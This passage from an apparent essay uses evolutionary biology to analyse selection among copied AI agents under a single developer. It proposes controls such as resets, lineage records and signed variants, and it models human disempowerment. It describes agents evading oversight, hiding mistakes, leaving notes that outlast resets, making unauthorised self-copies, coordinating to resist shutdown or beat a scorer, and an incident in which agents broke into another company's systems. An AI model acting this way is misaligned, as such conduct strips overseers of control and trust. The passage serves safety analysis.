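Here $W$ and $Z$ are the average fitness and average trait value of the cells in each body. The first term measures selection between bodies, and the second measures the average selection within them. For a trait such as uncontrolled cell division, the first term can be negative while the second is positive.

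Starting each body from a single cell reduces the second term. Its cells are then clones that differ only by new mutations. If the founding cell carries a selfish mutation, every cell in the body has it, and the body does worse than others. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* instead forms a body by gathering separate cells. Although their average relatedness in nature is 0.98, some lineages still cheat by avoiding the sterile stalk and getting more than their share of the spores. Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that formed by cell division. These findings favour restarting a population of agents from one copy rather than from a saved mixture. In the reset example, a single copy picked at random would have a 99 per cent chance of being free of the habit. If it did have the habit, every agent would too, and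 even a small sample would reveal it.

Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, called the germ line, early in development. The worm *C. elegans* does this after four rounds of cell division. Mutations in the rest of the body then die with it. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* (Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley, 2007) simulated a related arrangement within tissues such as skin, where a few stem cells renew themselves and their descendants divide a limited number of times before being lost. A mutation for faster division sometimes took over the tissue if it started in a stem cell, but never if it started in one of the short-lived descendants, however large its advantage. Takeovers became possible again when those descendants could renew themselves.

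For agents, the equivalent is to copy only from a protected file and never from an agent that has been working. Subagents make this harder, because an agent that starts them from its own memories is copying itself. A developer could require every subagent to start from the protected file and limit how many generations a chain of subagents can run. With a limit of three, a 5 per cent advantage per generation compounds to at most 16 per cent ($1.05^3 \approx 1.16$). The parent still has to tell the subagent what to do, though, and those instructions can pass on a bad habit.

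Selfish traits can also spread within a germ line. The stem cells that produce human sperm keep dividing throughout life, and mutations that make them divide faster become more common as men age. Some of these mutations cause developmental disorders in children. A developer that repeatedly replaced its reference copy with the highest-scoring candidate would run a similar risk. The effects would be worse because every agent descends from the reference copy.

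Honeybee colonies rely partly on policing. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers quickly remove them. Biologists long explained this by relatedness, since workers in a colony whose queen has mated with many males are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that workers also remove the eggs because doing so makes the colony more efficient. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) treats policing as a way to keep groups stable when their members' interests differ. Similarly, a developer could have software delete any instance that didn't start from an approved file. Relying on the agents to do this looks less promising, given that at most six of the agents in OpenAI's July incident considered alerting a human.

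Policing fails when the offender passes for a legitimate parent. Some Cape honeybee workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, develop a queen-like scent and lay eggs that become females like themselves. The host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that these bees have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, and that all the parasites in the affected region descend from one worker.

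### Cancer and the limits of the comparison

Cancer arises when selection among cells escapes the body's controls. A line of cells divides more than it should and may kill the body it depends on. Howe and colleagues call such cells "short-sighted" cheats, because nearly all cancers die with their host. Each cancer has to start again in a new body, so it has no time to evolve elaborate defences. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes them as long-lived lineages that accumulate mutations and evolve by natural selection over many generations.

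This suggests that resets have a benefit the table leaves out. A complete reset keeps a bad habit rare and also prevents agents from refining it over many cycles. A note about the habit, in a memory that the reset doesn't erase, would be the equivalent of a transmissible cancer. Even if few agents read the note, it could matter a great deal, because each group that used the habit could improve it for the next.

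The comparison does not extend to the origin of the defences. Bodies have tumour-suppressor genes because ancestors without them left fewer descendants. Selection between bodies, the first term in the two-level equation, favoured controls on selection within them. A sole developer is like a single body with no competitors, so that term is zero and people have to design the internal controls. The developer could introduce selection between groups by running ten separate populations of agents and deleting the worst, much as Muir selected between cages of hens. But it would then need a measure of each population's overall conduct that the agents couldn't fool.

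Agents also differ from cells in ways that help the developer. A stem cell has to divide to supply a tissue, and each division risks a mutation, but a developer can load an agent's file a million times without changing it. The developer can also compare two agents exactly and restore a copy from last year. But cells mutate without foresight, while an agent that understands the reset schedule could deliberately store what it wants to keep somewhere safe. The biological evidence is also less clear than the usual account suggests. Many animals, such as sponges, have no separate germ line, and laboratories have for decades kept flatworms that reproduce only by splitting, with no apparent harm. Howe and colleagues note that open conflict among cells seems rare even in animals where theory would predict it.

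### Proposals for governing AI reproduction

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by biologists and an AI researcher, makes the most demanding proposal. It calls for people to control when AI systems reproduce, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers think central human control of reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". Their reason is that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

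The argument is right about the direction of selection, but it overstates how hopeless imperfect control is. Resistance builds up because the surviving bacteria leave descendants. If a developer regularly replaces the whole population from a clean reference, agents that got past its controls leave nothing behind, unless they have reached a memory or machine that the reset does not cover. Such an escape is plausible. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but an agent that can copy itself elsewhere can end the developer's control of reproduction without any gradual selection for escape.

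Rana and Singh propose measures that are easier to audit. Developers of high-impact agent systems would have to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, adapters, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. They could release a system only if it met certain conditions:

- agents can't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision;
- every agent variant has a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it;
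- agents run in sandboxes, with independent logs of high-risk tool calls;
- the system passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance.

Lineage records would be especially useful after something goes wrong. OpenAI could retire its misbehaving research model and everything derived from it only because it knew which models those were. With good records, a developer could also retire a prompt or memory file and everything derived from it. Signatures would stop unapproved variants from running, as long as the agents can't access the signing keys. Neither measure prevents an approved agent from picking up bad behavior from an unsigned note.

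Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their release conditions are mostly prohibitions, and they give no figure for how much inheritance or unequal copying is too much. A rare habit spreads from agents to their copies when $h(1+s) > 1$, where $h$ is the probability that a copy keeps the habit and $s$ is the habit's copying advantage. A developer could use this condition to set a threshold, estimating $h$ and $s$ from its lineage records and pausing automatic copying whenever $h(1+s)$ for a worrying habit came near 1. A habit that also spreads through shared notes would need a stricter limit, and the developer can't estimate $h$ or $s$ for a habit it hasn't noticed.

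Rugbjerg and Olsson propose a more general test for bacteria that would also suit agents. It measures a strain's production half-life, the number of generations before output falls to half its original level. A developer could let a trial population copy itself for several hundred rounds, count the rounds until the share of agents that follow the rules has halved, and set its reset interval well below that number.

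### Whether a developer without rivals would accept the costs

A developer without rivals could survive the loss of output that these measures cause, and would have time for slow tests. Rugbjerg and Olsson warn that the strain with the highest initial yield can, after some generations, yield less than one that started lower, and a company in a hurry is more likely to pick the wrong strain.

A developer that can afford the measures may still not want them. Fermentation companies mostly keep their runs short, although continuous production would have advantages, because non-producing cells reduce the amount of product they can sell. A developer has a similar reason to act against agents that waste compute. But oversight evasion may not reduce measured output, so resets that prevent it would look like an expense with no benefit. The BCG limit concerns changes that may be equally hard to see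 in the factory, and an international body set it. A government might need to set a similar limit for a sole AI developer.

Pressure to drop the measures could also come from inside the company. If the developer lets one division skip its resets, that division's agents keep their skills, and its results will probably look better than the others'. If budgets depend on results, its budget then grows, and other managers, human or AI, have a reason to ask for the same exemption. Exemptions could therefore spread even without an outside competitor. To prevent this, the developer would have to put every division on the same reset schedule and let no one whose budget depends on the results control it.

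## Judging whether humans would lose power without any rivalry

Suppose a sole developer lets every division skip its resets, and oversight evasion spreads to all of its agents. People have still not lost power if they can switch the agents off and manage without them. They have dishonest software and probably a lot of waste. Residual selection costs humans their power only if five things happen:

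1. Heritable differences between agents persist from round to round.
2. The developer's choices favour variants that acquire resources or evade oversight.
3. The developer's checks fail to hold those variants back.
4. The variants come to sustain themselves without human help.
5. The developer cannot reverse the change, or will not.

If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a 17 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real figures, and a common cause could make the later steps much more likely. For example, managers who rely on the agents' own reports would miss both the failed checks and the growing independence that follows.

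People can lose power without getting poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth but have a shrinking say in how the economy uses its resources, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet even basic needs. Economic growth can hide relative disempowerment, so a developer could lose the ability to reverse course while its accounts looked excellent.

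### What rivalry adds at each step

| Step | What rivalry adds | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences persist | Haste to give agents shared memories and let them rewrite their code | The same tools save a sole developer work |
| Choices favour harmful variants | Pressure to copy whatever gets results soonest | Faulty tests and scores |
| Checks fail | Less time and money for reviewers | Concealment that reviewers don't detect |
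| Variants sustain themselves | Firms hand over servers and repairs to keep up; other firms' machines offer places to escape to | Agents that repair themselves are cheaper and more convenient |
| No reversal | A firm that stops loses its place to one that doesn't | Dependence on the agents, or failure to notice |

Rivalry matters least at the second step, because a faulty test rewards cheating no matter who owns it. It matters most at the fifth step, because a sole developer faces no competitive pressure against slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

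A developer without rivals can still lose the ability to stop using agents. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will soon take over. A student might decide against ten years of training as a power engineer for this reason, whether or not AI companies are competing. If enough students decide the same way, the developer may one day have nobody who can run its power supply without agents.

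The fourth step has the least evidence behind it. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents ran copies of their own model during the July incident. Even an escaped copy would depend on people to make chips, generate electricity and replace broken hardware, until machines did those jobs.

### Slack

A developer with no competitors can weaken selection among its agents by pausing, running fewer of them, or keeping methods that are slow or expensive. Companies with rivals can do the same, but they have done little of it so far.

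In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to give itself time to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

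Anthropic is also trialing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

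Counting days of delay leaves out part of what Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A developer with rivals can still stop. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training. But such pauses are brief and improvised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

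Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a general pause would hold only if the other leading companies joined it and could credibly show that they had slowed. A sole developer would need no such agreement and could wait two years for better checks without being overtaken.

Selection continues during a pause in training if the developer keeps copying agents by score. Suppose that 1 per cent of a developer's agents have a habit with a 5 per cent copying advantage, and the developer delays its next model for six weeks but still copies the current agents every night. After 42 nights, about 7 per cent of the agents would have the habit. To benefit from the delay, the developer would have to stop copying by score or use the time to find the habit.

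Running fewer agents helps more, because reviewers can check a larger share of the work. With 50 reviewers who each check 20 jobs a day, a developer can check every job if it has 1,000 agents doing one job a day each, but only one job in a hundred if it has 100,000. A company that sold its agents' labour in a competitive market would lose 99 per cent of its revenue by cutting from 100,000 agents to 1,000. A sole developer would lose the same output but could raise its prices or accept the loss.

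A sole developer can survive inefficiency, so it can also keep honest agents that are slower than dishonest ones. A competing firm with a 3 per cent profit margin may not be able to afford this if honesty reduces output by 5 per cent. Keeping honest agents reduces the selection for dishonesty only if the developer also stops preferring faster agents when choosing which to copy.

### Why the danger may persist

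A sole developer that took over its rivals' chips would have a much larger population of agents, in which rare variants arise more often. For example, a heritable habit of hiding mistakes might appear once in every million copies and have a 5 per cent copying advantage. Most new lineages with the habit would die out by chance in the early rounds, and about 9 per cent would survive. If the developer replaces 10,000 agents with fresh copies every night, a surviving lineage appears about once every three years. With a million agents, one appears about every 11 nights. The habit takes longer to reach half of the larger population, roughly 280 nights against 190, but it starts so much sooner that the developer has far less time to prepare.

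Having a single developer also makes flaws more widely shared. When several companies train models separately, a fault in one company's training need not affect the others, and different companies' models do cheat at very different rates. If there is only one training process, all models are exposed to the same faults. The developer could train several unrelated models, at several times the cost, but it has less reason to when no customer is asking for an alternative.

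The developer would also have no other company's results to compare with its own, which could show, for example, that its agents use twice the compute a job needs. It could keep an old model for comparison, but that model may have the same weakness. Outsiders can also catch problems that a developer misses. In July, Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its systems six days before OpenAI stopped the tests. Customers and other outsiders might still notice an intrusion by a sole developer's agents, but they would have no agents of comparable ability to investigate it.

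People also want results for reasons other than beating a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes about a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Managers at a sole developer could feel the same urgency. If a division of agents seemed close to curing a cancer, a manager who wanted to halt it for a month to check its memory files would have to explain the delay to patients.

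### When dependence favours helpful agents

The fourth step is to ask whether agents can do without people. Lo and Zhao model what happens while agents still need people, and find that this dependence can favour agents that help humans, under fairly narrow conditions.

In their model, each round is one cycle of training and deployment. With probability $p$, a shared failure hits every agent in a lineage at once, as a faulty update or a power failure might. Agents then leave copies only if someone restores them. In rounds without a failure, agents that help people leave a share $c$ fewer copies than agents that spend everything on their own copying. Suppose first that people restore only the helpful agents, and that agents can't restore themselves. If a share $f$ of the lineage's agents is helpful, the part of its long-run growth rate that depends on $f$ is

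$$p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$$

which is highest at $f = p/c$. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, selection favours a lineage in which half of the agents help. A lineage with no helpful agents grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. Helping works like insurance, much as the division of copies between task and conduct did in the earlier model by Brennan and colleagues.

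Selection favours helping only if the benefit goes to the agents that help. If helpful agents make people richer and people then restore all agents alike, every lineage gains equally, but helping still puts the helpful ones at a disadvantage. Selection then favours agents that don't help at all.

Real people make mistakes, and agents may have some ability to restore themselves. Let $a$ be the probability that people judge an agent correctly when they decide whether to restore it, and let $k$ be the agents' own capacity for repair as a fraction of the humans'. The share of helpful agents that selection favours becomes

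$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-a+k}{2a-1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. In the example, 90 per cent accuracy lowers the share from 50 to 38 per cent. If the agents also have a fifth of the humans' repair capacity, it falls to 14 per cent, and at a third it is zero. If the agents can't repair themselves at all, people still have to judge correctly more than 74 per cent of the time.

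For a developer that copies agents nightly, this insurance is worth very little. If a shared failure happens once a year, $p$ is about 0.003 per round, and a 10 per cent penalty for helping limits the favoured share to 3 per cent. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the result depends on how long a round is.

A sole developer can do better by giving helpful agents extra copies in ordinary rounds. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of an agent's normal number of copies, selection favours an entirely helpful lineage whenever $(2a-1)B \ge c$, however rare failures are. With 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. The developer must keep control of the copying and be able to recognise real help, and agents that fake helpfulness would make the developer's judgements less accurate.

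### How the advantage fades

Agents could spend resources on repairing themselves instead of helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, this change is abrupt. If people judge with 95 per cent accuracy and helping takes 10 per cent of an agent's resources, each unit spent on helping brings nine units of extra human repair. Selection favours helping as long as self-repair is less productive than that. Once self-repair is more productive, the favoured share of helpful agents drops straight to zero, so a developer might see no gradual decline beforehand.

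Growth in the number of agents can have the same effect without any new technology. If a fixed repair staff serves more agents, each agent gets less help from people, while its own repair capacity stays the same. In the example with perfect human judgement, if the agents have a tenth of the humans' repair capacity, selection favours a population in which about 40 per cent of agents are helpful. If the population grows fivefold and the staff doesn't, that share falls to 2.5 per cent, and at six times the original size it is zero. In a simulated population that can't keep growing without people, helping disappears during long runs without failures and returns after failures shrink the population. If the population can keep growing without human help, helping eventually disappears for good. A sole developer can prevent this by limiting its number of agents or hiring repair staff in proportion.

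The third threat is that people stop judging. Checking what an agent has done before restoring it takes effort, and the benefits of having helpful agents go partly to people who don't check. In the example, suppose some of the repair staff judge perfectly and the rest restore helpful and selfish agents equally often. If fewer than 49 per cent of the staff are careful, selection favours agents that don't help, and the careful staff get nothing in return for their effort, so fewer of them will bother. A single developer can prevent this more easily than a whole society can, because it can pay staff to check. But it bears only part of the harm that selfish agents do to the public, so it may pay for too little checking.

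More reliable AI makes the problem worse. Lo and Zhao also consider people who can keep the ability to work without AI, at some cost. Selection favours a population in which the share of people who keep this ability equals the probability of a serious AI failure divided by that cost. As AI becomes more reliable, this share shrinks, and so does people's power to penalise agents. Selection among humans takes generations and is probably too slow to matter, but companies can produce the same result in a few years, because they may see a backup crew that has gone unneeded for three years as a waste of money.

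### Whether humans and AI coexist

Selection can favour some helpful behaviour but less than people need. Lo and Zhao represent the growth of the human population per generation as

$$\gamma + \Lambda\,[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-]$$

where $\gamma$ is human growth without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit from helpful agents, $\beta_-$ is the harm from selfish ones, and $\Lambda$ rises with the number of agents per person. If the benefit and the harm are equally strong and $\Lambda$ can rise without limit, at least half of the agents have to be helpful for humans to keep growing.

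Under the model's assumptions, AI agents that depend completely on humans for repair can't drive human numbers to zero, even when too few of the agents are helpful. As the human population shrinks, it repairs fewer agents, so failures reduce their numbers and the harm they do falls. In one simulated run, only 20 per cent of agents were helpful, below the 32 per cent needed. Humans declined, the AI population collapsed, and humans recovered. This result offers some reassurance about extinction but very little about power, because the model measures only the number of people. A large human population could still have no say in how agents use the world's resources.

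When agents have some capacity to repair themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that had the same starting populations and differed only in when failures happened. Each round had a 10 per cent chance of failure, helping cost 20 per cent, people judged with 98 per cent accuracy, and the agents' own repair capacity was fixed. Too few agents were helpful at first, but human repair capacity grew with the human population and could raise the helpful share. Humans won if that share passed the required 32 per cent within ten human generations, which happened in 52 per cent of the histories. By the formula above, winning required human repair capacity to reach nearly six times the agents' own.

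Frequent early failures helped the humans. In one history where the humans prevailed, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of the AI population. In one where the humans declined towards zero, there was only one failure.

The 52 per cent is not a forecast, because changing the starting numbers or the agents' capacity for self-repair could make either outcome nearly certain. The simulation also assumes that all agents switch immediately to whatever behaviour selection favours. Elsewhere in the paper, populations that started out mostly helpful typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to that behaviour, which is longer than the whole race. People in the simulation influence agents only through repair, while a sole developer could also delete a lineage.

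Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters for agents with no self-repair, and the favoured share of helpful agents was high enough in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of an agent's normal copies raised this to 36.4 per cent. Both percentages depend on parameter ranges chosen for illustration, so the comparison is more informative than either figure. It suggests that a developer should reward helpful agents directly rather than rely on their need for repair.

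### Two other ways to lose power without rivals

Copies of one model could take power by agreeing on a plan. If one instance concludes that it should resist shutdown, others with the same weights may well conclude the same. This doesn't require any variant to leave more copies than another, so a developer that had stopped all selection among its agents would still face the danger. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale in July without any such selection, though their aim was to beat a scorer.

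If all of a lineage's agents do the same thing in each round, the lineage also loses the insurance that made helping worthwhile in Lo and Zhao's model. It can't have some agents help while others copy themselves, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, a 10 per cent cost and perfect human judgement, selection stops favouring help once the agents' repair capacity exceeds about 16 per cent of the humans', compared with 53 per cent for agents that act independently.

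The owner could also use obedient agents to rule everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. An owner with this ambition has a strong reason to keep agents from evading its control, which makes the fifth step of the selection chain less likely but leaves most people no better off.

The remedies for selection can make this danger worse. Approved versions, complete logs and central control of copying all make agents more dependable for their owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, which is close to the opposite of giving one organisation control over all copying. A compromise would let the developer run the agents but require outside approval for each new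 reference copy and for any large increase in the number of agents.

### Telling the routes apart

The first evidence of all three routes could be the same, for instance a report that agents have moved compute to an unlisted project. To tell them apart, an observer would need to find out how the behaviour spread and on whose behalf the agents acted.

| What to examine | Residual selection | Copies acting by plan | Rule by the owner |
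|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A rise over many rounds of copying | A sudden change in many copies, often when an opportunity appears | A change soon after an order |
| Records of copying | Agents with the behaviour left more copies because of it | No such link is necessary | No such link is necessary |
| Copying by lottery | The rise slows or stops | Little effect | Little effect |
| An unwelcome order from the owner | Some lineages obey less than others | Agents obey only while it suits the plan | Agents obey |
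| Targets of deception | Whoever scores the agents | Anyone who could stop the plan | Courts, governments and the public |

A shared memory complicates the first three tests. If a thousand agents read the same note on the same morning, their behaviour changes suddenly and without any copying, though no agent has planned anything. The observer should look for a note or message that preceded the change and check whether agents that couldn't read it changed too.

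The test of an unwelcome order also has a weakness, because agents with a long-term plan might obey every order until disobedience would succeed. The test is more informative if the order would take away something they couldn't easily get back, such as access to the signing keys. Even then, perfect obedience would not show that the owner was in charge, because agents that write all the reports the owner reads can influence the owner's orders without refusing any. An observer could check the reports by sending people to count the chips in a data centre, or by having staff repeat a few of the agents' analyses from the original data.

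Most of these tests require access that outsiders don't have. Amodei has proposed legally requiring leading AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports this. To assess a sole developer, evaluators would also need the records of copying and the instructions senior managers gave to agents. An owner planning to rule through its agents would have a strong reason to withhold those instructions, so a government would have to secure access before the developer became powerful enough to refuse.
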